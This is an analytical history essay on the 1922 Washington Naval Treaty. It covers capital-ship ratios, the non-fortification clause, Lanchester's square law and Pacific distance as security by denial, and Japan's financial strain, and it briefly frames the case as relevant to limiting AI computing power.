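# The Washington Naval Treaty as arms limitation without mutual deterrence

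## What the 1922 treaty limited and how the system ran until 1936

In the Washington Naval Treaty, or Five-Power Treaty, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their battleship fleets. Delegates signed it in Washington on 6 February 1922. It came into force on 17 August 1923 and lapsed on 31 December 1936, two years after Japan gave notice of withdrawal. For every five tons of battleships that the United States or Britain could eventually hold, Japan could hold three, and France and Italy about one and two-thirds each.

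All five signatories had been on the winning side of the First World War, and at its end none of them faced an obvious naval enemy. German crews had sunk most of their own fleet at Scapa Flow, a British anchorage, in June 1919. But the winners still faced the prospect of a building race among themselves. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history for the US Navy, lists several reasons why the governments wanted to avoid such a race, and puts cost first.

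The limits on battleships lasted for more than a decade, even though no signatory could threaten another with certain destruction if the agreement broke down. This makes the case relevant to anyone who wants to limit a contested technology by agreement, including AI computing power.

### Capital ships and the building programmes of 1921

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers. Both carried the heaviest guns afloat, but battlecruisers had less armour so that they could go faster. For ships built after 1922, the treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. Cruisers, destroyers and submarines fell below these limits and were called auxiliary ships.

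Navies considered capital ships decisive because only other capital ships could reliably stop them. Their armour protected them from smaller vessels' fire, and their speed and guns let them force a fight on anything weaker. Admiral John Jellicoe had commanded the British fleet at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. In a 1919 report held by the National Library of New Zealand, he wrote that a country whose fast capital ships met no equal opponent could drive the enemy's warships and seaborne trade from the seas.

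Some doubters expected submarines and aircraft to make the big ship obsolete. Jellicoe compared them to earlier enthusiasts for the explosive shell, the torpedo and the mine, and saw no prospect of either weapon defeating the capital ship within seventeen years, the two years it took to build one plus the fifteen of its useful life. Walter Long, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, took the same view in the House of Commons in March 1920. Hansard (1920), the record of parliamentary debates, records him calling the big ship the predominant factor in naval warfare and adding that every country that wanted a strong navy was laying down such ships. That was not true of Britain, which by Jellicoe's account would have none under construction once the battlecruiser *Hood* was complete. Both men also had an interest in defending the navy. But the governments that met in Washington worked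 from the same assumption, which explains why they were willing to treat capital ship tonnage as a measure of overall naval strength.

Jellicoe's count shows where the race was heading. In August 1919, the United States had 23 capital ships, built or under construction, that were above 30,000 tons and had guns larger than 12 inches. Japan had eight and Britain had one.

By November 1921 the American programme was the furthest advanced. Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916. One battleship was complete and the other fifteen ships were under construction, several of them 60 to 80 per cent finished or more, at a cost so far of more than 330 million dollars. Japan had launched the battleship *Mutsu*, had four more capital ships under construction, had gathered material for another two and had plans for a further eight. Britain was preparing to build four. The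 American delegation estimated their combined tonnage at 172,000, while Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, put each ship at about 50,000 tons and £10 million in his report to his government, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922).

### Hughes's opening offer

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 and read out the names of ships to destroy, beginning with American ones. Two earlier conferences at The Hague, in 1899 and 1907, had produced only resolutions that governments ought to study limiting armaments. Hughes's audience included admirals, foreign statesmen and some four hundred journalists. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) quotes one of the journalists, William Allen White, calling it "the most intensely dramatic moment I have ever witnessed".

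The plan rested on four principles. The powers would stop all capital-ship building programmes, whether the ships were under construction or only planned. They would also scrap some older ships. The limits would take account of each navy's existing strength. Capital-ship tonnage would measure that strength, and auxiliary ships would be allotted in proportion. Hughes thought half measures useless because each programme gave a rival grounds for the next. The following summarises the ship-by-ship schedule in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), the Senate's printing of the opening speeches and the proposal.

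| | New ships to scrap or abandon | Tons when complete | Older ships to scrap | Tons | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 |
| Together | 26 | 1,079,100 | 44 | 798,943 | 1,878,043 |

Japan was also to drop the eight ships it had only planned. The Associated Press dispatch in The Tampa Times that day gave the total as 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. The usual figure is still 66, but it excludes the four British ships on which work had not begun, while the tonnage includes them. In April 1922, a naval commentator wrote in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* that the three powers would give up over half of their capital-ship tonnage, built or building.

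Hughes wanted the same proportion for the rest of the fleet. The United States and Britain would each have been allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan 270,000 and 54,000. The conference did not accept this. Britain asked for the abolition of submarines, failed to get it, and then refused any limit on the ships that hunted them. Salmond records the argument that Germany had kept on average no more than nine or ten submarines at work around the British coasts at any one time, and Britain had needed at least three thousand vessels to contain them.

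The treaty adopted the offer on capital ships with a few changes. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older ship instead. In return, the United States could finish two of its nine incomplete battleships, and Britain could build two new capital ships.

### The terms of the treaty

The official American text, *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922), sets these ceilings in Articles IV and VII:

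| | Capital ships (tons) | Share, with the US at 5 | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

Many accounts give the first three capital-ship totals as 500,000, 500,000 and 300,000 tons. Those were Hughes's opening figures, which The Spectator (1921) reported a week after his speech, but Somogyi and Blanton still give them as the treaty's limits. The error preserves the 5:5:3 ratio but inflates the French and Italian share. The often-repeated figure of 1.75 for that share results only from measuring 175,000 tons against the wrong total.

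The capital-ship figures are ceilings on replacement tonnage, the most that a power could own once new ships had replaced the old. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches, though Britain kept the *Hood*, which already exceeded this limit at 41,200 tons. Carriers could reach 27,000 tons, but each power could have two of up to 33,000 tons and could convert them from hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. No other fighting ship could exceed 10,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 8 inches. The treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines a power could build, an issue that the parties returned to in London in 1930. It did not limit aircraft either, and Salmond regretted that it restrained the battleship while leaving free "the most formidable enemy which that ship may have to encounter".

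All these weights are in standard displacement. A ship's displacement is its weight, which varies a good deal with its load. The treaty therefore specified that new ships be measured complete, manned and ready for sea, with ammunition, stores and the crew's fresh water, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). A ton meant 2,240 pounds. Ships already complete kept the tonnage their own navy had given them, so the 1922 figures are not strictly comparable between fleets.

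Hughes had asked for a ten-year building holiday, and the treaty barred new capital ships until 12 November 1931. It made exceptions for the two British ships and the two American ones, and it allowed France and Italy to each lay down 35,000 tons in 1927 and again in 1929. From 1931 a power could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion and begin building the successor after seventeen. The replacement tables ran to 1942, when the United States and Britain would have had 15 capital ships each and Japan nine. That schedule never started as written, because in Article 1 of the 1930 London treaty the parties agreed not to use their right to lay down replacements between 1931 and 1936 (transcribed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

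Several rules were meant to stop governments from evading the ceilings. To keep them from rebuilding old ships into what were in effect new ones, the treaty let them add only protection against aircraft and submarines, up to 3,000 tons a ship, and forbade changes to side armour or main guns (France and Italy had more latitude). No party could build oversized warships for a country outside the treaty, hand over a warship to a foreign navy, or prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by stiffening their decks for 6-inch guns. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the owner of a ship due for scrapping had to remove its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and either its armour or its engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target.

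The treaty created no inspectorate and gave nobody the right to board ships and measure them. Each power had to tell the others the names of the ships it was replacing, the dates it authorised, began and finished each new ship, and that ship's displacement and main dimensions.

Article XIX, the non-fortification clause, bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. They agreed not to build new bases or fortifications, enlarge repair facilities or strengthen coast defences on named Pacific territories, though they could replace worn-out equipment. The clause covered American islands in the Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii or the islands close to the coasts of the mainland United States, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone. It covered Hong Kong and Britain's island possessions east of the meridian of 110 degrees, which left Britain free to fortify Singapore,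 and it exempted Canada's coastal islands, Australia and New Zealand. Japan accepted it for the Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Ryukyus, Formosa (now Taiwan) and the Pescadores, but not for its home islands. Salmond understood the clause's purpose as preserving distance, since a forward base brings a fleet closer to its target. Some historians argue that the whole treaty depended on this article.

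Any party could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, but the treaty would stay in force until at least the end of 1936. All five had to meet within a year of the notice. A party that thought its security had materially changed could call for a conference at any time, and a party at war could suspend most of its obligations if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. No article prescribed a penalty for a breach.

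### The tonnage that the powers kept

The treaty names the ships that each power could keep in 1922, and these fleets were not in a 5:5:3 ratio. The table gives the French and Italian totals in tons of 2,240 pounds, converted from the treaty's metric tons.

| | Ships kept | Tons kept | Share, US at 5 | Tons after the permitted American and British additions | Share, US at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
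| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 5 | 525,850 | 5 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 5.8 | 558,950 | 5.3 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 3.0 | 301,320 | 2.9 |
| France | 10 | 217,700 | 2.2 | 217,700 | 2.1 |
| Italy | 10 | 179,900 | 1.8 | 179,900 | 1.7 |

Britain thus began well above parity with the United States, and France well above parity with Italy. Britain's surplus partly reflected the age of its ships. The replacement tables in the British edition, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), divide each fleet into pre- and post-Jutland ships. Jutland had shown designers how much more protection capital ships needed. Of the 22 British ships, only the *Hood* was post-Jutland. Once the permitted additions were complete, the United States and Britain would each have three post-Jutland ships and Japan two. Japan would therefore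 have two-thirds as many of the most important ships as either rival, somewhat better than the headline ratio of three-fifths.

When France ratified in 1923, its representative declared that the treaty's ratios did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests and could not apply to other classes of ship.

### Limits without mutual deterrence

Under mutual deterrence, each side holds back because the other could inflict unacceptable destruction in return. A nuclear-armed country, for example, can still destroy an attacker's cities after suffering a surprise attack. Nothing like this existed among the five powers in 1922. Battle fleets were meant to defeat other battle fleets, and the loser had no other weapon that could devastate the winner's country. Blockade came closest, since it could deprive a whole population of food and fuel. But it took months or years, and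 a surface fleet could enforce it only after winning control of the sea, so only the stronger side could use it. Submarines were a partial exception, because a weaker navy could use them against merchant shipping. Germany had done this in the First World War and badly hurt Britain, but had still lost.

Salmond told his government that nations are not "even discouraged from going to war" by a proportionate cut in their armaments, and that once war came each side could fight with whatever its wealth allowed. He credited the treaty with two more modest benefits. It saved money, and it removed the temptation, which an open arms race creates, to attack a dangerous rival before that rival grows too strong. The second benefit is almost the reverse of deterrence, because it depends on making a rival's future strength predictable and not on fear of retaliation. If a party cheated or left, the others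 could protest, confer or build more ships, and Jellicoe estimated that a capital ship took about two years to build.

The treaty relied mainly on a ratio limit, a rule that fixes the parties' holdings in a set proportion. A position-preserving limit is any limit that leaves the parties' relative standing unchanged. These include ratio limits whose proportions follow what the parties already have, and freezes such as Article XIX, which contains no ratio. A rule that gave Japan the same ceiling as the United States would have limited both navies without preserving their relative standing.

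In a telegram of November 1921, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*, Hughes insisted that his government had based Japan's ratio on existing strength rather than choosing one. Counting unfinished ships in proportion to their completion, he put the true ratio of American to Japanese strength nearer 10 to 5 than the 10 to 6 on offer. Salmond saw that other yardsticks were available. A ratio based on need would have favoured Britain, with its scattered empire, over the United States, while one based on capacity to pay would have favoured the United States. Using existing strength avoided both arguments but left open what to count. Britain led in ships afloat, but the ships under construction in the United States were about to change that, so the decision to credit unfinished ships also affected which navy ranked first.

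### Dates, 1921 to 1936

- **12 November 1921:** The Washington conference opens and Hughes presents the American offer.
- **13 December 1921:** The United States, Britain, Japan and France sign a separate treaty on their Pacific islands.
- **6 February 1922:** The five powers sign the naval treaty.
- **17 August 1923:** The naval treaty enters into force.
- **20 June 1927:** The United States, Britain and Japan open a naval conference at Geneva, which ends without agreement.
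- **22 April 1930:** The five powers sign the London Naval Treaty.
- **December 1934:** Japan gives notice that it will end the Washington treaty.
- **June 1935:** Britain and Germany sign a bilateral naval agreement.
- **9 December 1935:** The second London naval conference opens.
- **January 1936:** Japan leaves the conference.
- **March 1936:** The United States, Britain and France sign the Second London Naval Treaty.
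- **31 December 1936:** The Washington treaty expires.

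## The view that the treaty held because no fleet could attack across the Pacific

One explanation for the treaty's long life is geographical. The most likely war between two signatories was between Japan and the United States, and thousands of miles of ocean separated their fleets. Whichever fleet crossed would arrive worn and far from a dockyard, and would meet an opponent fresh from its own bases. If both governments expected such an attack to fail, each could accept a limit on its battleships without needing a way to punish the other for cheating. Distance would then have discouraged attack, as fear of destruction does in nuclear arms control.

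### Security by denial

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, supplied the theory behind this view. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. For example, a British navy strong enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open was also strong enough to raid another country's coast and stop its trade. As a result, two governments can end up arming against each other even when both want to keep things as they are.

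Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage, meaning that holding territory is easier than destroying the other side's forces and taking it. It is milder still when the weapons that protect a state differ from those used to attack one. Oceans favour defence because the defender can use all its forces on its own side of the water, while the attacker has to bring its forces across and is vulnerable on the way.

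The important question for an arms agreement is how much a state loses if it complies and the other side cheats. If the loss would be small, the state does not have to arm on suspicion and can wait for clear evidence before responding. Jervis thought agreements had the best prospects where cheating would do the victim little harm but a complete breakdown would harm everyone greatly. This matters for the Washington treaty because it had no inspectors. If Japan had discovered an illegal American battleship, the Pacific would still have separated the two countries. If it had discovered the ship early, it would also have had time to respond, since the treaty's replacement schedule allowed three years to build one.

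Security of this kind works by denial, in which the attacker holds back because it expects to lose. Mutual deterrence works by the threat of punishment, which can restrain even an attacker that expects to win. Jervis regarded the two as equivalent in their main effect, since either lets both sides be secure at the same time and at moderate cost. But relative numbers matter more under denial. A country can ignore large changes in the size of its enemy's arsenal if its own surviving missiles can destroy the enemy's cities, whereas denial requires it to defeat the fleet that actually arrives, so the ratio between the fleets may decide whether it is safe. The delegations of 1921 therefore argued hard over ten percentage points in that ratio.

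Jervis called the naval treaties, as they affected Japan and the United States, "perhaps the most ambitious and at least temporarily successful" attempts to help both sides' defences at once. Japan accepted a fleet too small to beat the American one except near Japan, and the United States built no new fortifications on its western Pacific islands. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense".

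### The square law and the demand for 70 per cent

Naval officers had reason to think that even a difference of ten points would have a large effect in battle. The best-known statement of that reason is the square law in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), by the English engineer Frederick Lanchester. According to *The Fiske Model of Warfare*, a letter in the journal *Operations Research*, the American naval officer Bradley Fiske had anticipated the law in an essay that won the US Naval Institute's prize for 1905.

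The law applies to combat at long range. When soldiers fight hand to hand, most of a large army must wait to fight, so its strength grows only in proportion to its numbers. With guns, every man or ship can fire at once, so a larger force inflicts losses faster and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose that fleets A and B have numbers *A* and *B*, and that each ship destroys enemy ships at a rate *a* or *b*. Then each fleet shrinks at a rate set by the size of the other:

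d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Thayer Watkins of San José State University writes that, under Lanchester's test, two sides are equally strong if they lose the same proportion of their force in the same time. This means that *bB*/*A* = *aA*/*B*, and so *aA*² = *bB*². A fleet's fighting strength is thus the effectiveness of one ship (*a* or *b*) multiplied by the square of the number of ships (*A* or *B*). Dividing one side's loss-rate equation by the other's shows that the difference *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, so one can calculate how many ships the winner has left.

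Under the law, a side gains by concentrating its forces. Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) considers an army of 500 that fights two armies of 250, one after the other. The sides would be evenly matched in hand-to-hand combat, but if they have guns, the equations show the army of 500 winning with about 354 men left.

For ships of equal quality, a 10:6 ratio in numbers gives a 100:36 ratio in fighting strength. If the two fleets fought to the end, the ten ships would sink all six and eight would survive (the square root of 100 − 36). A 10:7 ratio gives 100:49, with about seven survivors. Moving from six ships to seven would therefore raise Japan's strength relative to the United States by more than a third.

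The assumption of equal quality mattered a good deal, because tonnage was easy to write into an agreement but only a rough guide to who would win. The treaty gave the American and British fleets the same ceiling. In the 1920s Captain Joseph Reeves, a department head at the US Naval War College, compared them using the college's method, which rated a ship by multiplying its capacity to absorb hits by its capacity to score them. At ranges of 24,000 to 30,000 yards, where the British guns had the advantage, he put the British fleet at three to six times the strength of the American one (Zimm 2009, *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*).

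Long before the Washington conference, Japan's navy had decided that it needed at least 70 per cent of American naval strength. In a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Sadao Asada traces this doctrine to the national defence policy of 1907. It rested on the premise that an approaching fleet needed to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet. An American fleet of ten would be only 43 per cent stronger than a Japanese fleet of seven, but 67 per cent stronger than a fleet of six. The exact threshold was a Japanese fleet two-thirds the size of the American one. War games and manoeuvres reinforced the 70 per cent figure until, in Asada's account, it became an obsession.

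American officers were working with nearly the same number. In February 1920 Admiral Robert Coontz, the head of the US Navy, said the navy needed a three-to-two superiority over Japan to make up for its inadequate Pacific bases. Japanese intelligence learned of this requirement. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief naval expert in Japan's delegation, thought the whole quarrel arose because both staffs had made the same calculation, which led the Americans to insist on 60 per cent for Japan and the Japanese to insist on 70.

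Ten ships would easily beat seven under the square law alone, so the 50 per cent premise makes sense only if something weakens the attacker before the battle begins.

### What the crossing cost

According to Zimm, American planners assumed as a rule of thumb that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles between it and its main base. Hulls fouled, machinery went without maintenance, morale fell and the enemy attacked along the way. The planners had not measured this figure, and they did not specify whether each 10 per cent came off the original strength or what remained.

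Japan is about 3,400 nautical miles from Hawaii. If a fleet loses a tenth of its original strength for every 1,000 miles it sails, ten American ships would arrive off Japan with the strength of 6.6. If it loses a tenth of its remaining strength each time, they would arrive with the strength of 7.0. The table uses seven for an American fleet off Japan and applies the same 30 per cent loss to a Japanese fleet off Hawaii.

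| Where the fleets meet | Ratio | American ships, effective number | Japanese ships, effective number | Fighting strength, US to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss from distance | 10:6 | 10 | 6 | 100:36 |
| No loss from distance | 10:7 | 10 | 7 | 100:49 |
| Off Japan | 10:6 | 7 | 6 | 49:36 |
| Off Japan | 10:7 | 7 | 7 | 49:49 |
| Off Hawaii | 10:6 | 10 | 4.2 | 100:18 |
| Off Hawaii | 10:7 | 10 | 4.9 | 100:24 |

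Japan could not hope to win a fleet battle off Hawaii at either 10:7 or the treaty's 10:6. Off Japan, seven Japanese ships for every ten American ones would meet the attackers on level terms, while six would be somewhat weaker. The same calculation gives the range of ratios at which both countries could feel safe at once. For every ten American ships, Japan needed seven to hold its own waters and more than fourteen to win off Hawaii. Between those figures, neither fleet could expect to gain by crossing the Pacific. A 10:7 ratio was at the lower edge of this range, and 10:6 was just below it.

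The result depends on how the crossing weakened a fleet. The table treats ten tired ships as seven fresh ones. This is correct if each ship loses 30 per cent of its capacity both to score hits and to absorb them, because 0.7 times 0.7 times 100 is 49, the square of seven. If the voyage harmed only the gunnery, the Americans would still have a strength of 70, equal to more than eight fresh ships, and even a Japanese fleet of seven would lose. The planners' figures are therefore best read as evidence of what officers believed. Both navies placed the dividing line between 60 and 70 per cent.

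By this arithmetic 60 per cent was slightly too low, but the United States partly made up for this by dividing its fleet. From the early 1920s it kept its twelve most powerful battleships in the Pacific and six older ones in the Atlantic. If the twelve had crossed immediately, they would have arrived with the fighting strength of about eight, against Japan's ten. To use all eighteen, the navy first had to bring the Atlantic ships through the Panama Canal, and Japan would probably have noticed.

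Japan also planned to wear the Americans down on the way. The treaty left its cruisers, destroyers and submarines unlimited, and Jervis counts this among the protections that Japan gained. But according to Zimm, the Japanese navy rehearsed this plan in many war games and map exercises and never located the American fleet early and accurately enough to concentrate its attacks.

American officers were not confident either. Zimm reports that they considered a margin of seven to six barely adequate, and that their own war games of a direct voyage to the Philippines generally showed that it could end in disaster. These doubts favoured the treaty by making an attack less likely, but Japanese doubts worked against it, because officers who thought 60 per cent too low read American insistence on that figure as a sign of hostile intent. Jervis quotes a Japanese spokesman who drew that inference during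 the argument over heavy cruisers at the London conference of 1930.

### How Article XIX protected the distance

All these calculations start from Hawaii because the United States had no main fleet base further west. Article XIX, the non-fortification clause, barred it from building one.

On the planners' own assumptions, the freeze on bases was worth slightly more to Japan than a ratio of 70 rather than 60 per cent would have been. Guam is about 1,350 nautical miles from Japan, so under the 10 per cent rule ten American ships starting from a base there would arrive worth 8.7. Their fighting strength would be 75, against 49 for the seven Japanese ships allowed by a 70 per cent ratio, which would put Japan at a disadvantage of about 1.5 to 1. With six ships and no American base at Guam, Japan's disadvantage was 49 to 36, or about 1.4 to 1.

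Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the Navy Minister who led the Japanese delegation, saw the trade similarly. Asada writes that Katō thought American bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more than fine bargaining over ratios, and accepted 60 per cent in return for the freeze. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the clause was meant to keep the Japanese, American and British fleets from reaching one another and, more narrowly, to improve Japan's chances in battle, since an advancing American fleet would have nowhere to restore its strength.

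Article XIX also met Jervis's second condition, the separation of offensive from defensive weapons. A battleship can defend a coast or attack one, and Jervis regarded naval forces as particularly difficult to classify. Bases are easier to classify by location. A fortified harbour at Guam would have threatened Japan, while one at Hawaii mainly protected Hawaii. American officials used this argument to keep Hawaii out of the freeze. The treaty limited bases according to their location, which restricted attack in a way that the tonnage limits could not.

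Under Article XIX, the United States gave up its plan for a main base in the western Pacific. The navy had never obtained enough money to build one, according to William Braisted's chapter on US Navy war planning in Goldstein and Maurer. In July 1920, a joint army and navy board still had a full fleet base at Guam on its list, behind Hawaii. Braisted writes that American naval officers saw Article XIX as the really stunning part of the treaty and spent the years until the Second World War trying to overcome it.

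American war plans show how much the difficulty of repairing and supplying a battle fleet on the far side of the Pacific would have slowed an attack on Japan. Planners had to solve this problem in every version of the plan for war with Japan, code-named Orange. According to an estimate of September 1922, the crossing would require 35 per cent of the American merchant marine and every American tanker. The fleet would also need a floating dry dock big enough for its largest ships, which would take eighteen months to build. In 1924 the navy's senior advisers declined to give such a dock priority over new warships. By 1928 the planners were unwilling to risk their heavy ships against Amami-Oshima, an island near southern Japan, until about 450 days after mobilisation.

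A government that needs more than a year to get its main force into action cannot gain much by suddenly breaking an agreement. Japan would have had time to see American preparations, protest and build in response. Jervis's argument depends on this kind of warning, and the Orange plans are the best evidence that Japan would have had it.

Article XIX had a loophole. The Joint Board decided in May 1922 that the article did not restrict mobile forces, and the navy secretly planned a portable base that it could tow across the ocean. The plan depended on floating docks that the navy did not have. For most of the 1920s, a shortage of money protected Japan at least as well as the article did.

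### The Four-Power and Nine-Power treaties

Distance could protect Japan and the United States from each other only if neither had a powerful ally on the other's side of the Pacific. In 1921 Japan had been allied with Britain for twenty years, and the US Navy's senior advisers assumed that the alliance could be directed only against the United States. If it continued, they wanted a US fleet equal to the British and Japanese fleets combined.

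The Four-Power Treaty of December 1921 replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance. The United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific and to consult in a crisis. Under the 5:5:3 ratio, Britain and Japan together could have had sixteen tons of capital ships for every ten American tons, which would have put the United States at a disadvantage of 256 to 100 under the square law. No American administration was likely to accept that ratio while Britain and Japan were allied. Ending the alliance allowed the Americans to count each fleet separately.

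For years, American planners kept working on plans for a war against both Britain and Japan. But they considered it only possible that Britain would join Japan, and by 1928 they thought Japan unlikely to attack unless Britain was occupied elsewhere or had promised to stay out. According to the 1922 estimate, the American fleet could sail directly to the western Pacific if Britain let it use Singapore. A change in British policy could therefore have removed some of the protection that Japan gained from distance.

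The Nine-Power Treaty dealt with China. Its signatories were the five naval powers plus China, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, summarises it as an affirmation of trade relations and of respect for China's territorial integrity, and says the three treaties together appeared to settle many of the tensions in the Pacific. The American invitation had already tied naval limits to an understanding on the Far East. For that reason, according to the April 1922 commentary published by Teaching American History, Japan's militarist press called the invitation "the greatest calamity" that had ever befallen the empire.

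The naval limits made it hard for the United States to fight in the western Pacific, so Washington needed some other assurance about how Japan would behave there. It received only a promise, as neither the Four-Power Treaty nor the Nine-Power Treaty obliged any signatory to use force.

### What the ocean did not protect

The argument that neither fleet could attack across the Pacific is strong for the Japanese home islands and Hawaii but weak for almost everything in between. The Philippines and Guam were American territory on Japan's side of the ocean, and even before the treaty American planners had expected to lose both at the start of a war. By the rule that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its fighting strength for every 1,000 nautical miles it sailed from base, ten ships that sailed the roughly 4,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to Manila would arrive with the strength of between five and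 six.

The navy tried to plan around this for several years. In 1923 its senior advisers called for an immediate advance to Manila Bay, which they thought the best site for a forward base. The plan required the garrison to hold out until the fleet arrived. The islands at the mouth of the bay had powerful guns, eight of them 14-inch, but the peacetime garrison numbered about 13,000. Local exercises in 1925 and 1926 showed that long-range bombardment could threaten even the naval facilities inside the final defensive position. In 1928 army officers in the islands estimated that the forts could last no more than 90 days, and the joint board then reduced the main task to holding the entrances to the bay. Theodore Roosevelt Jr, the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, had concluded in the mid-1920s that the early fall of the Philippines was "more than probable".

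Jervis acknowledged that the United States could not defend the Philippines without a force that would also threaten Japan at home. Some American officials thought the best solution was to give up the islands. Jervis argued that Japan would gain little from taking them, since the effort might leave it open to a counterattack. But the exposed islands gave the US Navy a permanent reason to want a fleet that could cross the Pacific, so the security dilemma that the treaty had eased around Japan's home islands persisted around Manila. Roosevelt expected that if the Philippines fell, the public would demand that the fleet sail at once, even if it was not ready.

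China was a more serious gap. Japan could reach Manchuria through Korea, which it already ruled, without facing enemy battleships. When its army seized the region from September 1931, the distance that protected Japan from attack also protected it from the consequences of the seizure. In Jervis's terms, a Japan that could defend itself could also resist American threats over China. The fleet limits stopped the naval powers from attacking one another, but they did not stop one of them from attacking a country outside the naval treaty, and they made it harder for the others to respond. Goldstein and Maurer write in their introduction that events in Manchuria exposed the flimsiness of the new order the conference had tried to build in Asia.

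Denial did not make the two navies expect peace. In February 1923 Japan adopted a revised defence policy that named the United States as the main enemy of both its army and its navy and predicted that a clash would become inevitable. Asada points out the irony that the Washington treaty had just made an offensive war across the Pacific infeasible for either navy. The treaty had reduced what each fleet could do but had much less effect on what officers thought the other side wanted to do.

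### The shrinking ocean

The barrier also weakened as technology changed. The US Navy was converting its ships from coal to oil, and its tanker fleet was growing. In the summer of 1925 Coontz sailed from Hawaii with 56 vessels, including twelve battleships, and visited Australia and New Zealand, which were about as far away as Manila. He presented the voyage as proof that the fleet could support itself far from home. Katō Kanji and his subordinates regarded it as a rehearsal for an attack on Japan. Both sides had reason to think that a flat loss of 10 per cent per 1,000 miles increasingly understated the attacker's strength.

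The square law describes two fleets that meet and fight until one is destroyed, but an aircraft carrier force could strike a harbour from over the horizon and leave. The US Army and Navy demonstrated this in a 1932 exercise, in which they practised recapturing Hawaii from an imaginary enemy. Aircraft from the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* attacked Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies.

Japan carried out such a raid in December 1941. In the table above, the whole Japanese battle fleet is worth about four ships off Hawaii, against ten for the American fleet. Zimm records that Japanese carrier aircraft sank five of the eight battleships at Pearl Harbor and damaged the other three. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded the Japanese fleet, wanted to keep the American fleet away from Japan's southward advance for at least six months. A single day's attack was enough for that, so the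 raiders did not have to win a gun battle or hold the islands.

Crossing the Pacific to take and hold territory remained as hard as the planners of the 1920s had feared. By 1934 the US Navy had officially abandoned the direct voyage to Manila and planned instead to advance from one captured base to the next. American forces did this in the war and did not return to the Philippines until October 1944, with a fleet far larger than any the treaty would have allowed. Carriers therefore undermined the part of the argument about sudden attack but left the part about conquest largely intact.

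Distance also does not explain why France and Italy observed the limits on capital ships, since they were neighbours on the Mediterranean and their bases were not frozen. For Japan and the United States, distance made it fairly safe to stop building against each other, but it cannot be what made them want to stop. The Pacific was just as wide in 1916, when Congress authorised the ships that set off the race, and the United States had no main base in the western Pacific then either.

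## The view that the treaty recorded money and shipbuilding strength

By 1921 the naval powers were struggling to pay for the race that had begun in 1916. Matthew Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy and a former Pentagon official, bases his explanation of the treaty on this financial strain. He argues that arms control usually formalises decisions governments have already made at home, and that a country's bargaining power depends on what it can build as well as what it has afloat. In his view, the three largest naval powers already wanted to end the race, and the ratio reflected how each expected to fare if it continued.

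Money also helps to explain France's conduct, which distance does not explain. France wanted a battle fleet equal to Japan's and larger than Italy's. According to John Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, it gave way mainly because it could not afford such a fleet while rebuilding after the war. It also had no large building programme to trade away.

### The finances of 1921

Japan was under the most strain. Its naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, also by Maurer. Wartime inflation explains only part of the increase. The economy shrank by more than 8 per cent in 1921, and the government was looking to Wall Street for loans while building warships to compete with the United States.

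Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the Navy Minister, had designed the "eight-eight" programme of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers that caused much of this expense. In February 1919 he admitted to a budget subcommittee of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the country could not compete with the United States. When he learned of the American invitation in 1921, he said that "there was no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he could.

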